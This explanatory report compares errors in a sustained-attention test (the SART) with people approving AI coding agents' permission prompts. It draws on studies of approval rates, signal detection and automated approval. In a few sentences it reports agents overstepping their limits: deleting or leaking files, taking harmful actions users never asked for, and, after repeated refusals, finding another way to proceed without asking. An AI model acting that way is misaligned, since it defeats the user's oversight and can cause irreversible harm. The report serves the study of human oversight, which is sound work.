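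For slower tasks, Killeen adds a model with two states. An attentive person lapses with probability λ at each step, and an inattentive person returns to attention with probability α. In the long run, the person is attentive α / (α + λ) of the time.

In one such task, children waited 2, 4 or 8 seconds for a circle to light up before they pressed a key. The model estimated that they were inattentive about 22% of the time after a 2-second wait and 60% after 8 seconds. The model has eight adjustable values for 12 data points, so a good fit is not surprising.

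Killeen also applied the two states to the SART, using the data from *Anatomy of an error* on how the risk of an error depends on the number of trials since the last no-go trial. To make the model fit, he had to assume that every no-go trial throws people into the inattentive state while they process the rare event. After n further trials, the share of people who are attentive again is

[α / (α + λ)] × [1 − (1 − α − λ)^n]

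| Last no-go trial | α per trial | λ per trial | Attentive in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back correctly | 0.115 | 0.258 | 31% |
| Pressed by mistake | 0.046 | 0.095 | 33% |

Killeen reads this as people brooding over their errors, and so returning to attention more slowly after an error than after a success.

The numbers fit that explanation badly. Killeen reports that the error rate levels off at 32% in both cases, which matches the long-run share of people who are attentive. In the fitted curves, errors therefore seem to become more common as attention returns. If the explanation were right, people would also be inattentive and largely blind to the digits for about two thirds of the task, yet they usually miss only 5 to 10% of go trials.

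Swapping the two labels leaves the arithmetic unchanged and gives a more plausible account. In this version, a no-go trial makes people attentive, and they become inattentive again after an average of about 9 trials if they held back and about 22 if they made an error. In the long run they are inattentive on about a third of trials, and on those trials they would press for a 3. This account is close to what Manly and colleagues proposed. But the equations don't specify what the two states are, so "attentive" and "inattentive" could equally be "checking" and "clicking".

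### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what each model's steps imply, with the two-state model's labels swapped. Most entries are inferences from the procedures, and the models' authors did not test them.

| | Click or check | Rhythm race | Cancelling time | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer no-go trials | More errors | Unclear | More errors only if people speed up | More errors |
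| Irregular pace, same average | Little change | More errors | Little change | Little change |
| Presses before an error | Faster | No different | No different | No prediction |
| Having to wait before pressing | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, but some remain | No errors after a long enough wait | Little change |

Click-or-check offers the clearest explanation of why rare no-go trials cause more errors. However rare those trials become, clicking never saves more than the extra time that checking takes, so the error rate should level off below 100% if the random variation in people's choices stays the same. The best-bias formula from signal detection theory has no such limit, so it predicts errors on nearly all no-go trials once they are rare enough. Experiments with much rarer no-go trials could distinguish the two.

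The error rate predicted by the two-state model levels off too soon as no-go trials become rarer. With Killeen's fitted rates, the model predicts errors on about 15% of no-go trials when they make up half of all trials, 24% when they are one in nine and 27% when they are one in twenty. The first figure is close to the 13% that Manly and colleagues found, but Wilson and colleagues found around 70% at one in twenty. To match both results, the rates of lapsing and returning would have to change with rarity, and the model has no rule for how.

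Hawkins and colleagues did not vary the share of no-go trials. They found that the timer became more regular during long runs of go trials, and allowing for this improved the model's score by about 140. On its own, a more regular timer would run out early less often, so rarer no-go trials, which make go runs longer, should lead to fewer errors. To match the evidence that rarer no-go trials increase errors, the timer would also have to speed up, or the decision would have to shift towards pressing.

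The basic race model treats every trial as independent of the last. It explains why the wrong press is fast, but not why the four presses before it are also fast or why people slow down afterwards. Killeen's cancelling-time account doesn't explain these patterns either. Click-or-check correctly predicts the direction of both changes, because a run of successful clicks makes clicking seem more useful and an error makes it seem less so.

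The cancelling-time account has difficulty explaining errors after a forced wait. If cancelling takes 343 or even 440 milliseconds, nobody who waits 450 should press by mistake, yet people who had to wait that long for the mask to change still pressed for 26% of the threes. In the race model, waiting gives the decision time to finish, but the decision can still be wrong. In click-or-check, clicking no longer saves time after a forced wait, so only random variation could lead anyone to click. The two-state model has the opposite problem, since it doesn't explain why waiting would help an inattentive person unless the wait itself restores attention.

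Hawkins and colleagues suggest combining a model of mind-wandering with their model of how a press comes about. Elkelani, Ribeiro-Ali and colleagues (2024) give a reason to try this in *Timecourses showing mind wandering and heuristic strategies interact complexly*. They had 78 people do the SART with go trials making up from 6% to 100% of trials, and concluded that the effects of mind-wandering and strategy on performance do not simply add up.

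## How do people respond to approval requests from software and AI agents?

People approve almost every permission prompt from AI agents. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 people, participants approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. People are far more selective about some other requests, such as browser warnings about malware. This is partly because malware warnings are almost always right, whereas permission prompts almost always concern something harmless. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that people have stopped reading.

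### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

Researchers were studying automatic approval long before AI agents existed. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or when the button labels stressed that the choice was voluntary. They were more likely to consent the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the long text people often have to accept before using a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people were so used to these agreements that they blindly accepted anything that resembled one.

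That experiment tested what makes people accept an ordinary request, not whether they would accept a harmful one. Akhawe and Felt (2013) came closer to testing that in *Alice in Warningland*. They recorded how Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million security warnings. The table shows the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

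| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost never false alarms. A connection warning could mean that an attacker is intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has misconfigured it. People who ignore connection warnings more often than malware warnings may therefore be responding sensibly to the higher rate of false alarms.

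The gap between the browsers arose partly because Firefox, by default, remembered that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned them at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspect site but visits another nine times. With the same behaviour, that person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Firefox also required three clicks to get past a connection warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much. Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's, and people still clicked through it more often.

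The study also found signs of fatigue in how people responded to Chrome's connection warnings. The most common error caused 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 82% of these and typically responded in about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57% of these, typically responding in 2.7 seconds. But the common error appears every time someone visits the same badly configured site, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people on a site that used to work. People may have responded faster to the common error because they recognised it, not because they were tired of warnings in general.

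Participants in two earlier laboratory studies clicked through 55 to 80% of connection warnings, compared with 33% for Firefox users who saw a similar warning. In one of these studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People seem to take more care when they have something to lose, so tests of AI permission prompts in artificial settings may make them look more careless than they are.

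### Habituation

In psychology, habituation means that a person's response to something weakens as they encounter it repeatedly. It differs from a habit, which is a learned tendency to do something when a familiar cue appears. Someone could stop noticing a prompt without learning to press a particular button, or could press "approve" by habit while still noticing the prompt.

Several brain-imaging experiments have measured habituation to warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity also declined for images of ordinary software, but more steeply for security warnings. They concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain works, not because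 they are lazy or careless. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that the pattern held across a five-day working week.

A person may need less effort to recognise a familiar image and still know what it says, so behaviour is better evidence of failure than a weaker visual response. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings much less by the end. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, people went on heeding most of them. This suggests that people weren't just learning that the warnings were unimportant, since a new appearance wouldn't make a warning any more important.

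### What users of Claude Code approve

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code while working on their own projects, a realistic setting that makes the rate hard to interpret. If at least 97% of the requests should be approved, someone who reads each one carefully will approve about as many as someone who reads none. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 93%. The increase could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

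Anthropic argues that many Claude Code users approve permission prompts by reflex. It contrasts these prompts with plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything they are shown. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and a plan may contain more to dislike than a single command. The contrast would be stronger evidence of reflexive clicking if plans and commands were equally likely to need changes.

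Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate leaves out actions that ran without a prompt, so it misses some of the least cautious behaviour.

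Those unprompted actions can do serious damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few cases fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. People are more likely to report accidents than uneventful sessions, so these counts don't measure how risky either practice is, but they do show that a harmful action can go ahead without a habitual click.

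### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a controlled test of whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

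Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%, so chance doesn't explain the low rate. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated replacement for the prompts, which blocked 937 of them. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
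|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved. If testers had refused at random, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. The testers who refused were therefore probably reacting to the command's content, and doing so more often when the danger was easier to recognise.

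The test's main weakness is that the testers had no files or customers of their own at risk. Like the participants in the browser experiments, they may have felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Their programming experience is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in one place and developers in another. Experience matters because someone who reads a command carefully may still approve it if they don't understand it.

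Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity (d′). If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, as real users do, d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, it would be zero. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could come from a minority who check everything or from a majority who check now and then. These two patterns would call for different precautions.

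Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. So serious harm does get past manual approval when people's real work is at stake. But the figures don't show how many harmful requests users refused, and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

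### How much does fatigue explain?

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like fatigue or habituation, and it fits the field experiment on permission warnings. But it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals of dangerous commands, since refusing at the early rate throughout would have produced about 179 refusals instead of 143. Testers already approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before a long series of prompts could have affected them. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their previous work, but the study didn't measure that.

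The lower figure is probably based on few people. If the refusal rate never rose above 17%, at most about 300 testers could have seen the dangerous command after 50 prompts, and only about 15 of them could have refused it. The drop from 17% would still be far too large to attribute to chance with 300 testers, but it would be much less certain with 60 testers and three refusals.

It is also unclear whether the number of prompts caused the drop, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Random placement would have made the testers who saw the command early comparable to those who saw it late. If the command instead appeared after a fixed time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and they might have approved the command whenever it appeared.

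Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what fatigue would mean for the number of prompts, using a simulation. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests and then gets steadily worse. In formal terms, the chance of a correct judgement after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer loses two percentage points with every further request and reaches the minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions and allowed the rest, 42% got through.

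On these assumptions, asking a person to check more can make a system less safe. But the result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulation doesn't measure how people tire. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, which is worse than the simulated reviewer at its most tired. If real users are like them, showing fewer prompts would prevent the later decline, but users would still fail to refuse most dangerous commands.

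### When bad requests are common

People refuse bad requests more often in studies where such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones, taking about eight seconds per decision.

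These participants distinguished between requests, approving an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post announcing that the user was travelling only 21% of the time. Allowing an excessive action wasn't always a mistake. Someone might be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight, though few people would welcome a command that wipes a database.

Another group of 35 first set a general rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something: always allow it, never allow it, or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with the first group's 40%.

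The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions. But even counting every action their rules blocked, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, but the difference was just as large among people assigned at random. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make people who had set rules more careful, perhaps because they felt they had already dealt with the risk.

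Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that were harder to judge. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal prompt doesn't reveal that the file contains the full invoices.

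The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second also saw the exact details of the command. The third saw those details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with a summary of the action's consequences. The table adds rough estimates of d′ and response bias (c), where a negative c means a lean towards approving.

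| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55% | 92% | 16 | 1.3 | −0.75 |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 | 1.4 | −0.56 |
| Details, instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 | 1.6 | −0.35 |
| Same facts with a summary | 24% | 86% | 33 | 1.8 | −0.19 |

With more information, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests but took about twice as long to decide. The added information accounts for most of the improvement; the summary may have helped further, but the plausible range for its effect includes no difference. The first group's 55% is therefore a poor measure of carelessness. People spent a median of 16 seconds on each conventional prompt, and many of their wrong approvals would have been reasonable given what they could see.

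People who saw the conventional prompt leaned strongly towards approving, even though half the requests were unsafe. The study had no long run of harmless requests that could have caused this. People may have expected most requests to be safe, or approved whenever they saw nothing wrong. With a prompt that hides the danger, even a careful person following that rule would approve many unsafe requests.

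The 34 people in Yan's study and the 20 in this one who judged every request from an ordinary prompt approved far fewer bad requests than the 86% in Anthropic's test. Rarity could explain the difference, since Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. But the studies also differed in who took part, how easy the danger was to see and how much attention the task drew to the approvals. None of them varied only the share of bad requests, so they can't show how much rarity matters.

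### What people say they do

Software practitioners differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines, or said that frequent interruptions defeated the purpose of using an agent.

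Most respondents also said they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% reported checking more carefully when a request would write or delete files or give the agent greater privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. If they do this reliably, a high overall approval rate matters less, because they are inattentive mainly to harmless requests. But they have to recognise risky requests at a glance, and a prompt to run an ordinary-looking script shows little sign of risk.

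These answers are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone respond to a prompt. The respondents came mainly from professional contacts and online communities, so they may think about permissions more than most users do. They may also have approved harmful commands without noticing, and they could not have reported those lapses.

People also don't always keep to the limits they set for themselves. In the survey, 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access to their computer, but nobody tested whether they would refuse when asked. Yan compared participants' later clicks with judgments they had made before the simulated day began, when they were shown examples of what the assistant might do. In the group that wrote rules, 56 of the later prompts concerned excessive actions that participants had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of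 them. Nearly half the group approved at least one. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, such as the low price of the travel insurance, while others may have stopped checking the requests against what they had wanted.

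## Where does an approval click resemble a no-go error, and where does it differ?

Approving a harmful command resembles pressing the key on a 3 in the SART because in both cases one response is nearly always right and takes almost no effort, and the rare exceptions come without warning. But anyone can recognise a 3 at a glance, whereas people often can't tell that a command is harmful, even with unlimited time. Pressing too readily therefore explains many SART errors but probably few mistaken approvals.

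| | SART | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Usual right response | Press (89% of trials) | Approve (nearly all requests) |
| Effort | One key press | One key press or click |
| Exception | A 3, about every ten seconds | A harmful request, perhaps days apart |
| Pace | A new digit every 1.15 seconds | The agent waits for an answer |
| Recognising the exception | At a glance | By reading and understanding the command |
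| Right response to the exception | Do nothing | Refuse, which interrupts the work |
| After an error | People nearly always notice at once | People may notice late or never |
| Cost of an error | None | From nothing to permanent loss, sometimes for others |
| How the readiness develops | Within minutes | Over weeks, but also within a session |

### What they share

Each harmless request that someone approves can make checking the next one seem less worthwhile. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The click-or-check model similarly predicts that a run of successful clicks in the SART makes clicking without looking more attractive.

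Mistakes may also restore people's attention only briefly in both cases. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. Participants caught half of these hidden faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when there was a task with correct code in between.

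This looks like the brief slowing after a SART error, but the evidence is weak. The one-in-eleven figure (9%) comes from only six people. Participants also caught 39% of the hidden faults that came before a visible failure, so if the effect of the failure had worn off, their detection rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%.

### A prompt that waits

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews ways to control an agent. Only one of them, approval during a task, pauses the agent until a person decides. Approvers therefore already have the extra time that experimenters had to impose on SART participants to reduce their errors. Anthropic's testers presumably had as long as they wanted, yet they approved 86% of dangerous commands.

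People don't always use the time they have. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and another said that with three hours left to deliver some work, he wouldn't read anything. This is haste too, but it comes from a decision about how to spend one's time, unlike a no-go error, in which the hand moves before the person can stop it.

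A SART participant who has stopped attending may go on pressing in rhythm, but someone who ignores a permission prompt does no harm, because the agent stays paused. Approving and refusing both require an action, so a wrong approval is a choice of the wrong response. It is more like swiping an item into the wrong bin in the airport game than like failing to hold back a press.

Refusing is usually more trouble than approving, and it may not settle the matter. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to proceed. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. Someone who expects a refusal to lead to more prompts or a workaround has a reason to approve that doesn't exist in the SART.

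### Recognising the harm, before and after

A user who reads every word of a prompt may still approve a harmful action. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it lets malicious code from an outside supplier read the user's SSH key, a file that works like a password for other computers.

Other problems are visible to people who know enough. In the programming study, beginners caught 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and they were looking for faults in code, not judging commands. Still, expertise probably matters for both tasks, whereas SART participants need no expertise to recognize the no-go digit, 3.

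People may also fail to recognise the harm afterwards. Manly and colleagues point out that mistaken actions, such as stopping at a green traffic light, are obvious to the person and onlookers, but that people tend not to notice when they fail to detect something. Approving a harmful command because it looks harmless is a failure of detection. Participants in the programming study missed 43 of 71 hidden faults, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

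Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file misuse. In the cases where it was known whether and when users noticed the harm, they noticed it immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. These figures probably make harm look easier to notice than it is, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, most of which involved stolen passwords or keys.

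A SART participant who presses on a 3 learns that the press was a mistake and can slow down. But an approver who never discovers the harm will remember the approval as one more success, which makes the next approval more likely.

### How well do people tell the requests apart?

The table uses signal detection theory to give rough estimates of these differences. It compares results at the standard share of no-go trials in Manly and colleagues' third experiment with three sets of approval rates. As before, a negative c means a lean towards pressing or approving.

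| | Pressed or approved when right | Pressed or approved when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SART, Manly and colleagues | 99% | 33% | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| Claude Code users and testers, Anthropic | 97% | 86% | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Simulated assistant, Yan | 94% | 40% | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 92% | 55% | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The SART groups that Bedi and colleagues tested had an average d′ of 2.7, which is also well above the values in all three approval studies. People approving requests are worse at telling good requests from bad ones than SART participants are at telling go trials from no-go trials, and in the Anthropic figures they also lean further towards saying yes.

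The Anthropic row is only an illustration, because the 97% comes from ordinary users and the 86.4% from the paid testers. But the low d′ doesn't depend much on the 97%. Even if the testers had approved 999 of every 1,000 ordinary commands, their d′ would have been only 2.0.

Pooling data across people also lowers d′ if some people approve much more readily than others. If that readiness varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, a typical person's d′ would be about 1.1 rather than the pooled 0.8, which is still far below the SART average.

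If approvers could distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones as well as Bedi and colleagues' participants distinguished a 3 from other digits, and still approved 97% of ordinary commands, they would approve about 21% of dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers approved four times that share. Making the testers less ready to approve wouldn't close the gap. A person with a d′ of 0.8 and no bias towards approving would still approve about 35% of dangerous commands and refuse about 35% of ordinary ones.

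Being ready to click "approve" changes the response criterion, c, so it can't explain such a low sensitivity, d′. The figures suggest that many approvers either didn't read the command or didn't understand it, but we can't tell from them which. The testers' refusal rate of 13.6% could mean that they read about one prompt in seven and recognised every danger in those, or that they read every prompt and recognised about one danger in seven.

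In the SART, reversing the rule showed that people had no trouble identifying the digit. Anthropic's study had no comparable condition in which testers were looking for dangerous commands, so it is unclear how many of these commands the testers could have recognised.

### Is clicking a reasonable choice?

Perhaps people approve without reading because reading isn't worth the time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes this argument about security advice in general. If following some advice lowers a person's chance of suffering a harm H by Δp, then it is worth following only if

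cost < Δp × H

Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Advice that prevented it completely would be worth following only if it took each user less than one second a day. He also found no evidence that a browser's connection warning had ever saved anyone from harm. On this view, people who ignore such warnings understand their risks better than the experts who criticize them.

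The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. If reading a request takes ten seconds and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person spends 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, reading for every harmful request caught. Reading is worthwhile only if the average harm avoided is worse than losing that much working time. For someone who sees 100 prompts a day, reading them all would take about 17 minutes a day and prevent one harm every ten working days on average.

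This calculation assumes that readers catch every harmful request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds and caught 45% of the unsafe requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, reading at that speed and success rate would be worthwhile only if the average harm exceeded about ten hours of work. When prompts give little information about what a command will do, skipping them becomes more reasonable.

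Some harms are also easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues found that the damage was easy to repair in 31% of the reports where they could tell how recoverable it was. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% of practitioners said they manually review an agent's changes. Someone who approves a file change without reading the prompt but inspects the file later may be checking at a more useful time.

But a later check can't undo permanent damage. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 40% of the harms with known recoverability were at least partly unrecoverable. A few very large losses can also make up most of the average harm. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful requests set the user back 15 minutes each and the other destroys 1,000 hours of work. The average harm is then just over ten hours, so reading every request saves time on average, provided it catches all the harmful ones. Yet at 100 requests a day,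 a user would see a disastrous request only about once in 1,000 working days, so most users would wrongly conclude from experience that reading was a waste of time.

The calculation also changes when somebody else bears the loss. Herley notes that American banks generally reimbursed victims of online fraud, so customers had little to gain from protecting themselves. His case against phishing advice doesn't depend on this, because he also counted the banks' losses, which came to only 33 cents per user per year, or less than three minutes at the minimum wage. An agent with access to a company's database could cost customers and colleagues far more than that. Approving its requests without reading them may then be reasonable for the person who clicks but leave everyone else worse off.

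The simple calculation also treats each request separately, although one unnoticed mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model in which unreviewed errors spread. If r is the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, and β the strength of the spreading, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

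(r − h) / (2βh)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With reviews costing ten seconds and one action in 1,000 causing 50 minutes of harm, h is three seconds. Without spreading, reviewing nothing would be cheapest. With β at 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%, so reviewing about a fifth of the actions pays. The model is conceptual and nobody has measured β for real agents, but it shows why the average harm of a single mistake can be a poor guide.

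People can also choose which requests to read. Suppose a one-second glance at each request picks out a tenth of them, and that tenth contains 80% of the harmful ones. Glancing at 1,000 requests and reading 100 of them takes 2,000 seconds and catches 0.8 harmful requests on average. The time spent per harmful request caught falls from 10,000 seconds to 2,500, or about 42 minutes. Reading selectively may therefore be worthwhile even when reading everything is not.

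People may not always make such a choice. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked properly, for instance when a source the AI had cited turned out not to exist. In most cases, the confident participants who missed hidden faults weren't knowingly accepting a risk to save time either, since they believed the code met the requirements.

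### Does "habit" mean the same thing in both cases?

Manly and colleagues introduce absent-mindedness with a story from the 1983 FA Cup Final. A Brighton defender let a Manchester United player past him to score, then raised his arms in celebration before he realised his mistake. Psychologists call this an action slip, in which a familiar action replaces the intended one.

Pressing on a 3 fits this description well, because the participant means to hold back and usually knows straight away that the press was wrong.

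A wrong approval is a slip in this sense only if the person meant to refuse such requests and could see that this was one of them. An example is approving an obvious command to wipe a database and noticing the mistake a moment later. A person who approves a harmful build command that looks innocent does what they intended, but wrongly believes the command is safe. None of the approval studies counted these two kinds of error separately.

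The readiness to press in the SART also changes faster than an everyday habit. In Manly and colleagues' third experiment, the same people did every condition in a session of about an hour, and their readiness to press depended on how common threes had been in the past few minutes.

A habit in the stricter sense persists when circumstances change. Psychologists often test for one by making the result of an action worthless and seeing whether the person or animal keeps doing it. A dangerous command provides such a test only if the person knows that approving it would have a bad result, and many approvers may not.

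Approval habits seem to change both slowly and quickly. Some practitioners reported growing carelessness over time, and refusals declined within a single session of Anthropic's test. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish these causes.

Some of the habit may come from other software. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people and AI agents respond to 16 types of manipulative screen design, such as boxes ticked in advance. They attribute people's failures partly to "habitual compliance", a tendency to go along with whatever a screen proposes, which is much broader than a readiness to press one key. They also cite earlier research in which people fell for manipulative designs they had recognised. That is closer to pressing the key for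 a 3 while knowing it is a 3, but those people may have decided that resisting was too much trouble.

With permission prompts, the habit may lie more in skipping the reading than in clicking, since even a careful person has to click "approve" dozens of times a day. Response times would help show how often people skip the reading. Someone who approves a long command within half a second can hardly have read it, while someone who takes 16 seconds has not simply failed to hold back a finger movement. Anthropic published no response times from its test.

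## Which remedies for SART errors could work on approval requests?

Remedies that slow people's responses work well in the SART, but people can already take as long as they like to answer a permission prompt. Dialogs that make people look at the important part of a request are more promising, as are automated checks that don't depend on people's attention.

How much a remedy achieves also depends on whether people would recognise a harmful request if they looked. Suppose a remedy only makes people more reluctant to approve, so that they refuse 10% of ordinary requests instead of 3%. If they could tell harmful requests from ordinary ones as well as SART participants tell digits apart (a d′ of 2.7), they would approve 8% of harmful requests instead of 21%. With a d′ of 0.8, the rough estimate for Anthropic's users and testers, they would approve 68% instead of 86%.

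### Longer movements

Wilson, de Joux and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program*, had people respond in the SART by moving a mouse cursor to a stimulus that was either near or far. People responded more slowly and made fewer commission errors when the stimulus was far. They reported about as many unrelated thoughts as in a version without the movement, and the extra demands were mainly physical. The longer movement therefore seems to have given people time to stop, without making them more attentive.

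Mensen, Holland and colleagues (2022), in *Prolonging the Response Movement Reduces Commission Errors*, also found fewer commission errors with longer movements when people had to pick out agricultural targets. Scores that combined speed and accuracy showed no benefit, presumably because the slower responses offset the drop in errors.

The equivalent for approval prompts would be an approve button that people have to drag or hold down. This could help someone who recognises a dangerous command while already reaching for the button, but someone who hasn't read the command would just drag or hold the button without reading. If this added a second per prompt, a person who sees 100 prompts a day would spend less than two extra minutes on them.

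### A second way to say yes

Bedi's two-key version of the SART stops people from giving the same response every time. With the usual single key, students made errors on 45% of no-go trials. With two keys, the error rate was 19% when both keys were equally common, 18% when the split was 70–30 and 29% when it was 90–10. Each version had only 20 students, but the drop from 45% to 19% is too large to attribute to chance.

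The second key may have worked mainly by slowing people down. Correct presses took 514 milliseconds with two equally common keys and 351 with one, and errors fell by about 0.16 percentage points for each extra millisecond. When Seli and colleagues told students to respond slowly, errors fell by about 0.15 points per millisecond. The similar rates suggest that varying the responses added little beyond the slowing, though the two experiments tested different people and the match could be a coincidence.

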